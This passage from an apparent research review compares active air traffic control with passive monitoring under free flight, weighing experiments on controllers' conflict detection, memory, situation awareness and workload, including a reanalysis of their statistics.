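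Controllers remembered 16.67 percent of aircraft altitudes after active control and 6.25 percent after passive monitoring. The difference came close to statistical significance without clearly reaching it. They remembered fewer than 30 percent of lateral positions, and their role made no difference.

The altitude result agrees with Hopkin's hypothesis about the generation effect, but memory was so poor in both roles that it probably contributed little to detection. Controllers correctly recalled the altitudes of almost three of 17 aircraft after active control and about one after monitoring, so they must have relied mostly on the display.

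Workload rose with traffic load on both the questionnaire and the objective measures, but did not differ significantly between the roles. Metzger and Parasuraman suggest that active controllers had less monitoring to do but also had to resolve conflicts, and that these two effects cancelled out. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* offers another explanation, that workload was high in all conditions and left little room for a difference. This explanation fits high traffic better than moderate traffic, because the measures still rose between the two loads, so there was room for a difference between the roles at moderate traffic.

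Hilburn and Pekela (1999), in *Free Flight and the Air Traffic Controller*, report a similar pattern from four simulation studies. Controllers' workload seemed to depend more on the amount of traffic than on whether it operated under free flight. They also observed that controllers had difficulty monitoring free-flight traffic. Controllers may therefore fall behind the traffic without feeling busier than usual, and a planner who judged free flight by workload alone could overlook the delay.

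### Why monitors fell behind only in high traffic

The spare-capacity theory fits these results worst, because it predicts that monitors gain most in heavy traffic. However, the theory has a partial defence, since it assumes that monitoring leaves a person with more capacity, and the workload results suggest that it didn't.

The internal-model theory fits the results better because it predicts that extra work will hurt monitors more than active controllers. But active control gives controllers no extra evidence of conflicts between aircraft they have not cleared. The experiment is a poor test of the vigilance theory because conflicts were not rare, with seven or eight in a run, and a simulator run is short compared with a working shift.

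Passive monitors might also detect conflicts later than active controllers even if both groups attended to, remembered and understood the traffic equally well. Active controllers can simplify the traffic by separating a pair of aircraft early, which passive monitors cannot do. This may make little difference with 11 aircraft, but with 17 the unresolved pairs could add up to more than a monitor can check in time.

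An experimenter could separate these explanations by recording an active controller's run and showing it to a passive monitor, so that both saw the same simplified traffic. If the monitor still reported conflicts later than the active controller, simplification could not be the reason. If the delay disappeared, a free-flight system might avoid it by having pilots or software resolve conflicts earlier, without making the controller responsible for clearances again.

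Monitors' reports were not delayed in moderate traffic, which is evidence against the objection that they merely waited before they clicked. A habit of waiting should delay reports at both traffic loads. The objection could still hold in a narrower form if active controllers hurried more in high traffic to stop problems from piling up, since monitors had no such reason to hurry.

Less involvement does not always do the most harm in heavy traffic. Claudatos (2018), in *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection*, analysed data from eight retired controllers who worked at two traffic levels, with and without automation of routine tasks. The controllers were slowest to detect conflicts when they had fewer aircraft and the automation was on. Claudatos suggests they may have had too little to do. Detection became significantly worse with more aircraft only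 when the automation was off.

The results do not contradict each other, because these controllers were relieved of routine tasks, whereas Metzger and Parasuraman's monitors could no longer direct aircraft. But taking work away from a controller can evidently hurt performance in light traffic and help it in heavy traffic, depending on the work. It is safest to apply the 2001 result only to monitors who lose the means to resolve conflicts, in traffic of about 17 aircraft.

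### Whether controllers should keep separation authority

Metzger and Parasuraman concluded that taking separation authority away from controllers makes them slower to detect conflicts that they may later have to resolve. They stressed that the delay was greatest in dense traffic, which free flight was supposed to accommodate. Aircraft in dense traffic already have less time to recover from an emergency, and a controller who takes longer to notice one reduces the safety margin further, so even a two-minute delay matters.

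The conclusion about authority is harder to defend because active controllers both had the authority and did the work. A full test would need all four combinations of having or lacking authority and doing or not doing the work, and Metzger and Parasuraman compared two of them.

| | Controller issues clearances | Controller does not issue clearances |
|---|---|---|
| Controller has separation authority | Active control in the experiment | Pilots manoeuvre, but the controller may veto |
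| Controller lacks separation authority | Controller relays someone else's decisions | Passive monitoring in the experiment |

If having authority is enough to keep controllers alert, those who can veto manoeuvres should detect conflicts early even on days when they veto nothing. If the benefit comes from choosing and issuing clearances, those controllers should do no better than passive monitors. In that second case, a law or procedure that left controllers formally responsible while pilots or software separated aircraft would preserve their authority but not the benefit to conflict detection.

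The full recommendation partly avoids this problem, because Metzger and Parasuraman favoured proposals in which a controller on the ground stays actively engaged, keeps separation authority and has aids for detecting and resolving conflicts. The experiment supports leaving authority with controllers only if they also stay active.

If miss rates differed little between active and passive controllers, then active controllers also missed roughly two-thirds of the conflicts in high traffic. Their authority to separate aircraft could not help with conflicts they had not seen. Taken at face value, the experiment is at least as strong an argument against giving one controller 17 aircraft in unstructured airspace as it is against passive monitoring.

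In *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management*, a doctoral thesis based on three simulations, Metzger (2001) found that detection aids could help controllers as long as the aids worked reliably. Metzger and Parasuraman later studied what happens when an aid's reliability varies in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*.

A supporter of free flight could also object that the experiment tests only the backup. Pilots would look for conflicts first, and the controller's delay would matter only when they failed. Suppose pilots miss one conflict in a hundred and a monitoring controller misses 65 in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both would miss the same conflict less than once in a hundred. An active controller working alone with the same miss rate as the monitor would miss 65 in a hundred. The pilots' figure is invented, and the failures might not be independent,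 since the same confusing situation could mislead both. Still, the whole system can be safer even if controllers are worse at detecting conflicts as monitors. To compare the systems, an experimenter would have to measure the pilots' performance too.

Metzger and Parasuraman acknowledge that their controllers were not used to traffic without fixed routes, and that training or earlier experience, such as some military controllers have, might reduce the delay. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain a difference between the roles, because the airspace was equally unfamiliar in both. But the controllers may have compensated for it more easily in the role they had practised for years.

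Other researchers have varied some of the conditions that Metzger and Parasuraman kept fixed. Remington, Johnston and colleagues (2000), in *Visual Search in Complex Displays*, varied the regularity of the traffic as a separate factor in four experiments on conflict detection. Mercer, Gomez and colleagues varied the controllers' tasks, the traffic density and the length of the runs in a single-controller, single-sector NASA simulation. Combining these approaches with a direct comparison of roles would show whether the monitors' delay shrinks with practice or grows over a long watch.

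Metzger and Parasuraman also likened their monitors to people who supervise highly automated systems, because both lose the authority to decide. The comparison is plausible, but they didn't test it. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* notes that trust may develop differently when people monitor machines. The frequency of failures could matter as much. A monitor who sees seven or eight potential conflicts in one run has good reason to keep looking, while someone who supervises reliable software may see no failure for months and start to check it less carefully, as participants did in Parasuraman's earlier experiments with automated engine monitoring.

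## Direct tests of awareness, memory and workload

A controller who reports a conflict late may have lost track of the traffic, or may understand it well but be slow to search it for conflicts. Metzger and Parasuraman's detection times can't distinguish between the two. Other experimenters asked controllers about the traffic, tested their memory of it and had them rate their workload. In the most detailed of these studies, controllers took about twice as long to answer questions about busy traffic when they only watched it as when they directed it, even though they found watching easier.

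### Sixteen controllers in an invented sector

Ben Willems and Todd Truitt ran this study for the FAA and described it in *Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control*. Sixteen fully qualified controllers from 12 en route centres across the United States took part. They all worked an invented high-altitude sector, so that nobody had the advantage of familiar airspace. It had one-way airways and place names such as "UPPER" and "MIDLE", and the controllers had four 40-minute practice runs to learn it.

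Each controller then worked four 30-minute runs, one for each combination of role and traffic load. An aircraft entered the sector about every two minutes in low traffic and every minute in high traffic. Each run started with a short briefing and aircraft already in the sector, as when one controller takes over from another.

In the monitoring runs, controllers had no contact with pilots. The computer handed aircraft off to the next sector and updated their labels on the display. Controllers could still call up routes and use the other display tools. Willems and Truitt told them only to monitor the traffic and deliberately kept the instruction vague to see what they would do. Controllers didn't have to report conflicts, so the study provides no direct evidence of how well they detect conflicts while monitoring.

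Willems and Truitt meant the monitoring runs to approximate an advanced stage of free flight, but the traffic was a recording of aircraft that an expert controller had directed. It lacked the unannounced manoeuvres that would make free flight hard to follow, so monitors might do worse with pilots who separated themselves. However, because the expert had already kept the traffic in order, a growing number of unresolved pairs can't explain the monitors' difficulties, though it might explain the late reports in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment.

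### Slower answers about busy traffic

The experimenters tested awareness with SPAM, in which the display stays visible and the experimenter times the answer. They telephoned the controller with six questions in each run. Three were about the present, such as which of two named aircraft was higher, and three were about the future, such as which of two aircraft would reach an intersection first. Ordinary calls from neighbouring sectors came over the same line, so a ringing phone didn't always mean a question.

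Controllers answered questions about the present at roughly the same speed in three of the four conditions, but took about twice as long when they monitored high traffic. Whether they monitored or actively controlled traffic made no difference to how quickly they answered questions about the future.

Monitors may have answered more slowly because they took longer to find the aircraft. Active controllers had spoken to the pilots and probably knew where to look, while monitors had to pick out two callsigns on a crowded display. But questions about the future also named two aircraft, so a slower search should have delayed those answers too. Perhaps the time controllers needed to project the tracks varied so much that it hid the difference.

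Detecting a conflict depends on projecting the traffic, and the lack of an effect on questions about the future would, taken alone, suggest that monitors can do this as well as active controllers. But a controller also has to compare present altitudes to find a conflict, and monitors were slower to answer that kind of question. They were slower only in high traffic, which is also where Metzger and Parasuraman's monitors did worse than active controllers.

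The statistical tests make these results look more precise than they are. When 16 people each work in two conditions, a test of the difference should have 15 error degrees of freedom, which reflect the number of independent cases available for estimating random variation. Willems and Truitt report 47, evidently because they treated three answers from each of 16 people as 48 independent cases. But someone who is slow to answer one question will probably be slow to answer the next.

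A rough correction is to assume the worst case, in which a person's three answers contain no more information than one. The F value, which compares the size of an effect with random variation, then falls to about a third of the published figure. With 15 error degrees of freedom, the corrected value must exceed 4.54 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

| Comparison of answer times | Published F | F in the worst case |
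|---|---|---|
| Monitoring against active control, high traffic, questions about the present | 26.8 | About 8.6 |
| High against low traffic, monitors, questions about the present | 20.6 | About 6.6 |
| Whether the pattern differs between present and future questions | 12.8 | About 4.1 |

The finding that monitors answered questions about the present more slowly in high traffic still holds after the correction, but the different pattern for questions about the future may not.

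Another weakness is that each condition had only three questions about the present. The instructions to participants assign the two roles to different scenarios, so the questions probably differed between roles. One hard question in the high-traffic monitoring run, perhaps one that named two aircraft in a crowded corner of the sector, would have slowed down all 16 controllers. Willems and Truitt checked that the questions took equally long to read out, but questions of equal length can differ in difficulty.

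### Better memory after active control

At the end of each run, the aircraft symbols stayed in their final positions on the display, but their labels moved to the bottom of the screen. Controllers had to match each label to its aircraft. They matched more labels correctly after active control than after monitoring, and more in low traffic than in high. The slowdown in answers with monitoring depended on traffic load, but the memory loss did not clearly do so.

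The effect of role was modest (F = 5.93, with 4.75 needed for significance), and the 12 error degrees of freedom imply that only 13 controllers contributed data. But the result is hard to attribute to surprise or a lack of time, because controllers knew before each run that a memory test would follow, and monitors had more time to rehearse.

Willems and Truitt suggest that monitors may have had little motivation to make plans for the traffic, since the pilots would follow those plans only by chance. If so, part of the memory loss came from having no duty to intervene. The vague instructions did not make these monitors responsible for taking over, and a monitor who might have to do so would have more reason to plan.

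### Did monitors notice the loss?

After each run, controllers rated their situation awareness overall and separately for aircraft positions, future positions and possible losses of separation. The three separate ratings were lower in high traffic. None of the four ratings differed significantly between monitoring and active control, even though the objective tests favoured active control. Willems and Truitt concluded that a monitoring controller could have a false feeling of good awareness.

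This conclusion is plausible but less well supported than it sounds. Willems and Truitt found a difference between the roles in high traffic when they analysed all four ratings together, although no single rating showed it clearly. Controllers may also have judged their awareness against what each role required. Someone who only has to watch can reasonably feel well informed while knowing less than they would need to direct the aircraft.

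Active control did not guarantee good awareness either. Two supervisors who observed the active runs rated controllers' awareness as below average in high traffic and thought the controllers planned ahead less well. But the controllers answered questions about the present just as quickly in high traffic as in low. Willems and Truitt acknowledge that the supervisors may have expected busy controllers to do worse. Quick answers about two aircraft may also reveal little about a controller's grasp of the whole sector. The supervisors did not rate the monitors, because monitors did too little for an observer to judge.

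### Where the controllers looked

An eye tracker recorded where controllers looked and for how long. Their role had no clear effect on the overall number or length of fixations (when the eye rests on one point), or on blinking or pupil size. Stern and colleagues (1994) had found that people blinked more and had longer fixations as they spent more time monitoring a simple radar display. Thirty minutes of monitoring may have been too short to produce a similar change, and it was too short for a good test of the vigilance theory.

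Willems and Truitt also measured how predictable the order of glances was. Their index is zero if knowing what a controller is looking at doesn't help predict the next glance, and it rises if certain objects tend to follow one another. In high traffic, glances were less predictable under active control than under monitoring. Willems and Truitt suspect that active controllers looked for information they needed for their plans, while monitoring controllers reacted to whatever appeared on the display.

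A simpler explanation is that active controllers had to look at whichever aircraft was calling, and the calls came in no fixed order. An unpredictable scan also isn't necessarily better, since a monitor who checks every aircraft in a regular order might find conflicts that a busy controller overlooks. The study didn't measure conflict detection, so it can't show which way of scanning worked better.

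The results on fixation length are contradictory. In the results section, controllers looked at objects on the radar display for less time per glance under active control. In the discussion, they looked for longer, which is taken to suggest that active controllers processed the information more deeply. If the results section is correct, the same reasoning would suggest that the monitors did. Until the contradiction is resolved, fixation length can't be used as evidence of deeper processing in either role.

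### Students under manual and automated control

Rantanen (1993), in *The Effect of Active and Passive Control*, had tested controllers' memory several years earlier. His participants were 21 students who had completed two or three university courses in air traffic control. They worked a simulated approach sector at Daytona Beach, Florida, handling aircraft that were landing or had just taken off.

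In the manual run, students directed arriving aircraft to the runway and departing aircraft to their routes. In the automated run, aircraft followed published routes that kept them apart, and students watched for deviations. Students still confirmed contact with each aircraft, cleared arrivals for their approach and handed aircraft off, so the automated run removed most control decisions but was not pure monitoring.

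After about 20 minutes, Rantanen stopped the simulation and had the students turn away from their displays. Each student drew the aircraft on a paper map from memory, with details such as altitude, speed and heading, and then drew the situation they expected two minutes later. A position counted as correct if it was within 5 nautical miles, an altitude within 1,000 feet, a heading within 10 degrees and a speed within 10 knots.

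| What students recalled | Manual run | Automated run |
|---|---|---|
| Correct headings | 20.4% | 9.5% |
| Combined score for position, altitude, heading and speed | 37.3% | 31.1% |

Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in the combined score was only barely so (p = 0.049 according to the appendix). Positions, altitudes and speeds showed no significant difference on their own. Students also predicted the traffic equally well in both runs, which disappointed Rantanen, who had expected active control to help prediction most.

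The same students took part in both of Rantanen's runs (labelled Experiment I and Experiment II), five days apart. One group began with the manual run and the other with the automated run. This design is better than comparing two separate groups, and the order made no significant difference to recall. However, the runs differed in their traffic as well as in the student's role. Aircraft flew the headings that students gave them in the manual run but followed fixed routes in the automated run, so one traffic pattern may have been easier to remember.

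The test was also demanding. About ten aircraft were on the display when the simulation stopped, and Rantanen asked for eight details about each. Students left many blank, and he had to drop four of the eight from the analysis. They took about ten minutes to complete both maps, long enough to forget much of what they had known at the start. They always marked positions first, within seconds, so positions are probably the best evidence of what they had in mind. Students recalled positions no better after manual control.

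Rantanen considered the results insufficient to accept or reject his hypothesis. His pilot study with four professional controllers found no significant difference between manual and automated control, but four people are too few to show much. He noticed that the professionals had to stop themselves from directing the traffic. If they were planning clearances they couldn't give, they were less passive than the design assumed.

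The memory tests in the three studies favour active control, but for different details. Metzger and Parasuraman found somewhat better memory for altitudes, Rantanen for headings, and Willems and Truitt for which aircraft was which. Neither Metzger and Parasuraman nor Rantanen found better memory for positions. Controllers may be remembering what they say, since a clearance includes a callsign and often an altitude or heading, but seldom a position. This explanation would fit Hopkin's hypothesis well, but the evidence for it is a few weak results from studies that were not designed to test it.

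### Why removing flight strips is different

Other experiments seem to contradict Hopkin. In the early 1990s, researchers tested whether controllers would suffer if they no longer had to write on flight strips or arrange them. Willems and Truitt cite *En route ATCSs' use of flight progress strips* (Vortac, Edwards and colleagues, 1993), a 1994 report by the same group, and *Controlling traffic without flight progress strips* (Albright, Truitt and colleagues, 1994). In their summary, these studies support the view that a lighter workload can maintain or even improve controllers' thinking, although the controllers interact less with the task.

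Differences in which work the experimenters removed explain most of the contradiction. Suppose a controller sees that two aircraft at 35,000 feet will come too close. The controller decides to send one of them down to 33,000 feet, gives the clearance, listens to the pilot's readback and writes the new altitude on a strip. Removing the strips eliminates only the writing, so the controller still has to find the conflict, choose a solution and check that the pilot complies. A passive monitor does not choose a solution or give a clearance, and may not know that somebody has changed the aircraft's altitude until the display shows it.

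Controllers working without flight strips can also get the missing information elsewhere, as Koenig's controllers did when they called up flight plans on the screen, but a controller who only monitors has no comparable substitute for making decisions.

The strip experiments are therefore good evidence that controllers can do without writing clearances down, but they provide little evidence about the other parts of Hopkin's hypothesis, working out a clearance and speaking it. Rantanen tested nearly the reverse. His automated run removed most decisions but kept some routine communication, and he found a small loss of memory. Willems and Truitt removed both decisions and routine work, so we can't tell from their experiment which of the two mattered.

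Hopkin also suggested giving monitors an extra task to keep them involved. Controllers in the strip experiments managed without a clerical task, which is a reason to doubt that every such task would help. But those controllers were still making decisions, and a monitor who makes none might benefit from recording every altitude change. An experiment could test this by giving only some monitors strips to update. A useful version of the task would direct attention to possible conflicts, because writing leaves a monitor less time to search for them.

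### Why monitors' workload differed between studies

Controllers in Willems and Truitt's study rated their workload every five minutes on the ATWIT scale from 1 to 10. At both traffic loads, they gave lower ratings when monitoring than when actively controlling. Ratings stayed constant during monitoring runs but rose slowly during active ones. Even in the busiest active run, the average was about 6, which Willems and Truitt attribute either to controllers' tendency to underestimate their workload or to the simple airspace.

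The scoring may have exaggerated the difference somewhat, because the computer entered a 10 if a controller did not respond within 20 seconds, and active controllers took longer to respond. But controllers also said afterwards that the active runs were harder, and in high traffic they took longer to answer the phone when they were in control.

Metzger and Parasuraman found no significant difference in workload between active control and passive monitoring. In the free-flight simulation by Endsley and colleagues, controllers rated their workload higher when pilots had more freedom. Willems and Truitt found the opposite of Endsley's result. Differences in the controllers' remaining duties and in the traffic are more likely to explain this than the choice of rating scale, since both teams used ATWIT.

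| Study | What controllers still had to do | Traffic they watched | Workload compared with active control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willems and Truitt | Watch, with no duty to report conflicts | Recording of an expert's control | Lower |
| Rantanen | Watch for deviations and handle routine communication | Fixed routes without conflicts | Equal for most students |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | Find and report conflicts | Free flight with scripted conflicts | No significant difference |
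| Endsley and colleagues | Keep aircraft separated | Pilots who changed course on their own | Higher |

Monitoring removes the work of choosing and issuing clearances. The remaining work depends on how hard the controller has to search and how serious a miss would be. Controllers who monitored in Willems and Truitt's study had orderly traffic and nothing in particular to find, so their workload fell. Those in Metzger and Parasuraman's study had to find conflicts they couldn't prevent, which may have offset the clearance work they no longer did. Controllers in Endsley's simulation still had to separate the aircraft while pilots made changes the controllers had not planned.

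An older result fits this explanation. According to Rantanen, Krol (1971) found that controllers had a lighter workload when they actively controlled an aircraft than when they monitored its track. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people supervise machines, saw this as evidence that being able to predict an aircraft's behaviour reduces workload. Controllers can predict an aircraft well when it is following their own instructions, but a monitor has to allow for what the pilot might do. By the same logic, traffic on known routes should be easier to monitor than traffic under free flight.

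However, this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the four studies also differed in their participants, airspace and active tasks. A direct test would be to show the same controllers the same recorded traffic twice, once asking them only to watch and once making them responsible for reporting every conflict. If responsibility for finding conflicts causes the extra workload, controllers should rate their workload higher when they have that responsibility, even though the display is the same.

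Lower workload does not necessarily make a controller more effective. The National Research Council considered both underload and overload important for understanding controllers' errors. In Willems and Truitt's experiment, monitors had less work but answered questions more slowly. The researchers took this as evidence against the idea that monitoring frees mental capacity for keeping track of traffic, but these monitors had little reason to use any spare capacity. Metzger and Parasuraman's monitors had a reason, since they had to report conflicts, but their workload was no lighter. So neither experiment shows what monitors could do with both a clear duty to find conflicts and plenty of time to search.

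## Free-flight simulations and replays without a clean comparison of roles

Researchers who doubt that controllers can monitor free flight often cite simulations that did not compare monitoring with active control in the same traffic. In some, every controller only monitored, while in others controllers kept issuing instructions as routes became less regular and pilots gained freedom. These studies can't isolate the effect of monitoring, but they help explain why free-flight traffic is hard to follow. Controllers often no longer know what a pilot will do next, which may account for part of the delay that Metzger and Parasuraman found under monitoring.

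### Monitoring aircraft that separate themselves

Duley, Masalonis and colleagues (2001), in *Air Traffic Controller Performance and Workload Under Mature Free Flight*, simulated the stage of free flight at which pilots keep their own aircraft separated from others. All the controllers monitored a sector with a 50-mile radius in four 30-minute runs. Two runs had 11 aircraft and two had 17, the same as Metzger and Parasuraman's averages. At each traffic load, one run contained conflicts and self-separations and the other contained neither.

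Duley and colleagues defined a conflict as an actual loss of separation, which was marked by a red circle around each of the two aircraft. In a self-separation, one aircraft changed its altitude or speed to avoid a potential conflict. Controllers had difficulty detecting conflicts, even though pilots were handling separation.

A pilot's own manoeuvre can also be hard to see. Suppose two aircraft are flying at 480 knots on tracks that cross at right angles, each 80 nautical miles from the crossing point. If one pilot slows by about 41 knots, the aircraft will pass 5 miles apart. But after a minute, the slower aircraft is only about 0.7 miles behind where the controller would expect it. A climb is easier to notice because the altitude in the aircraft's label changes.

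Overlooking a manoeuvre can cause problems even when the manoeuvre solved the conflict. A controller who hasn't noticed it projects the wrong track for that aircraft and may detect its next conflict late. The controller may also interfere with the solution. For example, if two aircraft are at 35,000 feet and one pilot has just begun to climb to 37,000, a controller who sends the other aircraft to 37,000 recreates the conflict.

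The experiment can show how monitors perform with more aircraft, but not whether active controllers would have performed better. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers did worse in heavy traffic in both roles, so poor performance in heavy traffic is not by itself evidence against monitoring.

### Direct routes and unannounced deviations

Unlike Duley's team, Endsley and colleagues included ordinary active control. They compared normal airways with three alternatives: direct routes, deviations that pilots announced, and deviations that they did not announce. Ten controllers from the Jacksonville centre worked a simulated high-altitude sector of that centre twice in each condition, for 80 runs in total.

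Storms and turbulence gave the pilots reasons to deviate, and each script contained 13 to 18 deviations. On normal airways and direct routes, pilots asked for permission and waited for the answer. When pilots only had to announce a deviation, they began it during the radio call, and a controller who saw a problem had to call back and refuse. When they did not announce it, the controller had to notice the deviation and ask the pilot to explain it.

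The simulation produced 13 operational errors, the FAA's term for losses of separation that a controller allows. Seven occurred with unannounced deviations and six in the other three conditions combined. If errors were independent and equally likely in every condition, seven or more of the 13 would fall in that condition only about 2.4 percent of the time. But the errors may not be independent, because a controller who has lost track of the traffic can make several in a row. The researchers counted only whether each controller had made any error in a condition, and their test gave a probability of 8 percent, which is the safer figure. The difference is worrying, but ten controllers were too few to establish it.

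Supervisors from Jacksonville observed the runs and rated controllers' performance lower when pilots could deviate at will, whether or not they announced it, than on normal airways. They also thought controllers paid less attention and were worse at detecting deviations from instructions when pilots made unannounced changes. The controllers rated their own performance about the same in all four conditions, and their ratings were almost unrelated to the supervisors' (a correlation of 0.08). Neither set of ratings was significantly related to the number of errors. The supervisors almost certainly knew which condition they were watching, and it is unclear what they counted as a deviation when pilots were free to deviate.

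The questions that controllers answered from memory provide more detail. The table compares each of the freer conditions with normal airways.

| What controllers had to know | Direct routes | Announced deviations | Unannounced deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of all aircraft in or near the sector | No clear difference | Worse | Worse |
| Airline part of the callsign | Worse | No clear difference | Worse |
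| Next sector the aircraft would enter | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Which aircraft the weather would affect | Worse | No clear difference | Worse |

Controllers did not lose awareness steadily as pilots gained freedom. On direct routes, pilots still needed a clearance for every deviation, so controllers had the same authority as on normal airways, but they already knew less about where aircraft would go next. Aircraft on direct routes can leave the sector at almost any point, whereas the exit point of traffic on an airway is known from the route. In this simulation, the loss of route structure was enough to weaken controllers' projections, even though controllers had not moved to monitoring.

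These results are statistically fragile for the same reason as Willems and Truitt's answer times. The researchers treated each freeze as a separate case, so the published tests use up to 298 error degrees of freedom, while ten people in four conditions provide only 27. With 27 degrees of freedom, an F value must exceed 2.96 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The F values for the results in the table range from 3.18 to 4.76, so several of the differences might no longer be significant after a correction.

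Endsley and colleagues concluded that passive monitors of free flight may have poorer awareness, a higher workload and less ability to intervene in time, but the controllers they tested were not passive. These controllers spoke to pilots about as often and for about as long in every condition, and the number of altitude and heading changes did not differ significantly. The computer may have counted some of the pilots' own manoeuvres among those changes, which could hide a drop in clearances. Only speed changes became less frequent. Controllers mostly use speed changes to keep aircraft spaced along an airway, so they needed fewer on direct routes.

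Endsley and colleagues mention passive processing as a likely cause of the poorer awareness, but they mainly attribute it to the traffic becoming less predictable. That explanation fits better because the controllers remained busy. Some controllers evidently tried to restore predictability by asking pilots entering the sector about their intentions.

The rise in workload also depends on the measure. After each run, controllers gave higher workload ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire and another scale. But their ATWIT ratings during the run were only about 7 percent lower on normal airways, which was not a significant difference. Willems and Truitt used ATWIT when they found lower workload under monitoring, so the choice of scale may explain part of the contrast between the two studies.

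### Replays of real errors

Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, showed 20 controllers at the Atlanta centre re-creations of 14 operational errors that had happened there in 1993 and 1994. A system called SATORI replayed the radar picture together with the recorded conversations between controllers and pilots, so the participants could not control the traffic. Each watched errors from the part of the centre's airspace where he or she was qualified.

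A replay covered the ten minutes before the error and stopped twice, two minutes before the loss of separation and at the moment it occurred. At each stop, the screen went blank, and controllers marked the aircraft on a map and answered questions about them. They knew that the replay would stop, but not when, and the researchers had not told them about the errors.

| What controllers had to report | Correct |
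|---|---|
| Pairs that had lost or would soon lose separation | 86.2% |
| Aircraft present | 67.1% |
| Altitude, within 300 feet | 59.7% |
| Heading, within 15 degrees | 48.4% |
| Number in the callsign | 38.4% |
| Whether an aircraft was turning or flying straight | 35.1% |
| Speed, within 10 knots | 28.0% |
| Aircraft that had not yet completed a clearance | 23.2% |

The figures for altitude, heading, callsign, turns and speed cover only the aircraft that a controller had marked on the map, so controllers knew even less about the traffic as a whole. Controllers placed aircraft an average of 9.6 miles from their true positions. An aircraft at 480 knots covers that distance in 72 seconds, so some of the error may reflect how long ago the controller last looked at it.

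The controllers could hear the clearances in the original radio calls, but they seldom remembered which aircraft were still carrying them out. That would fit the generation effect, since somebody else had made the decisions. However, active controllers might also stop attending to an aircraft once they have given it a clearance, and the study had no active group to check this.

Controllers did much better on the question about separation problems, which matters most for safety. As the number of aircraft rose, they reported a smaller share of them and were less accurate about most details, but they identified separation problems about as well as before. Endsley and Rodgers suggest that controllers pay less attention to some aircraft and details so that they can keep track of more important information. If so, a controller can have a very incomplete picture of the sector and still notice a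 pair that is about to lose separation. Poor memory for altitudes or callsigns in the other experiments is therefore weak evidence of poor conflict detection.

The 86.2 percent is nevertheless a generous estimate. The researchers asked controllers which pairs had a problem, while a working controller has to notice the problem without being asked. By the time they asked, the pair was at most two minutes from losing separation. They also did not score false reports, so controllers could name extra pairs without penalty.

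Replay is an extreme form of monitoring because the viewer cannot intervene and has no responsibility for the outcome. The controllers also started watching the traffic only ten minutes before an error, with about 13 aircraft on the display, compared with the 8 or 9 typical for the centre. A controller monitoring free flight would have longer to become familiar with the traffic and would have to prepare to take over. Replay is easier than free flight in one respect, because the viewer hears another controller's plans over the radio, which most controllers monitoring free flight would not.

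The replays also show why comparing roles across studies is risky. Multiplying the share of aircraft reported by the share of correct altitudes suggests that these viewers knew the altitudes of about 40 percent of all aircraft. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers remembered fewer than 17 percent after active control. This gap is not good evidence that watching a recording improves memory, because the Atlanta controllers knew the airspace and the two memory tests differed.

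Endsley and Rodgers also asked controllers to rate the workload they would have felt directing the traffic. The ratings were higher at the moment of the error than two minutes earlier. High workload may have contributed to the original errors, but the viewers may also have rated it higher because they could see that something had gone wrong.

### What a monitor gains from knowing pilots' intent

If unpredictable traffic is the problem, telling controllers what pilots intend should help by reducing the number of altitudes they have to check. Above 29,000 feet, controllers in the 1990s kept aircraft 2,000 feet apart vertically. Suppose there is traffic at 31,000, 33,000, 35,000, 37,000 and 39,000 feet, and an aircraft at 31,000 starts to climb. A controller who knows that it will level off at 33,000 has to check two altitudes instead of all five.

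Turns create the same difficulty. A pilot who turns 10 degrees to avoid a storm is almost 7 miles off the old track after five minutes at 480 knots. Two aircraft that would have passed 10 miles apart could then pass 3 miles apart. Unless the controller knows which way pilots will turn and when, any two aircraft in a fairly wide area could come into conflict.

Active controllers know much of this from their own clearances, which monitors don't issue. Missing information could therefore explain part of the delay in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, and their comparison of roles cannot separate its effect from that of passivity.

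Researchers at the NLR, the Dutch national aerospace laboratory, tested free flight with and without information about pilots' intent. Hilburn, Pekela and Bakker reported on this work in 1998, and *Air-Ground Integration Experiment* (DiMeo, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2002) summarizes the results. When controllers did not know pilots' intent, they made no more errors in judging possible losses of separation, but they reported more possible conflicts.

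The additional reports may have been sensible, because more pairs of aircraft remain possible conflicts when the controller doesn't know the pilots' plans. The controller has to keep watching those pairs or interrupt pilots who have no conflict. Neither would necessarily show up as an error in a short simulation, but both could become a problem in a busy sector.

According to DiMeo and colleagues, both ratings and objective measures suggested that free flight could reduce controllers' workload compared with conventional control. In light traffic, the reduction was larger when controllers knew pilots' intent, but sharing intent brought no apparent benefit in heavy traffic.

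That is disappointing, since Metzger and Parasuraman's monitors fell behind in heavy traffic. One possible reason is that information about intent takes time to use. A controller has to hear or read each pilot's plan, find the aircraft and compare the new path with the rest of the traffic. DiMeo's team also describe a study by Corker, Fleming and Lane (2001), who varied how many aircraft separated themselves. Controllers reported high workload when most aircraft did so, apparently because of the additional communication. A plan shown next to the aircraft on the display might take less time to use than one given by radio.

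Other evidence suggests that missing information about intent is at most part of the explanation. In the simulation by Endsley and colleagues, no measure of awareness or workload differed significantly between announced and unannounced deviations, and neither did the supervisors' ratings. Only the count of operational errors suggests that the announcements helped. The controllers who monitored traffic in Willems and Truitt's study watched orderly traffic and could call up the aircraft's routes, but they still took longer to answer questions when traffic was heavy. The controllers in the replays heard the clearances but forgot most of those still in progress.

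These studies don't rule out a considerable effect of intent, because a sample of ten controllers could easily miss one and none of the studies gave monitors and active controllers equally good information. An experimenter could do that by showing pilots' planned altitudes and turns to half of the controllers in each role. Missing information would explain the delay if monitors with the plans reported conflicts as early as active controllers who also had them. If the monitors were still slower, they would lack something that the plans don't provide. Remington and colleagues used this kind of design to study the regularity of traffic, combining route and altitude restrictions in four ways.

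### Whether the Dutch results conflict with the American ones

Studies on both sides of the Atlantic found that controllers have difficulty monitoring free-flight traffic. Hilburn and Pekela suggested that this might be a fundamental obstacle to moving controllers into a free-flight system. Their review covers four NLR experiments. The first two examined workload and monitoring, the third a new display, and the fourth a mix of aircraft that could and could not fly under free flight. Only the fourth linked real pilots with controllers, while the others used computer-generated traffic and simulated responses.

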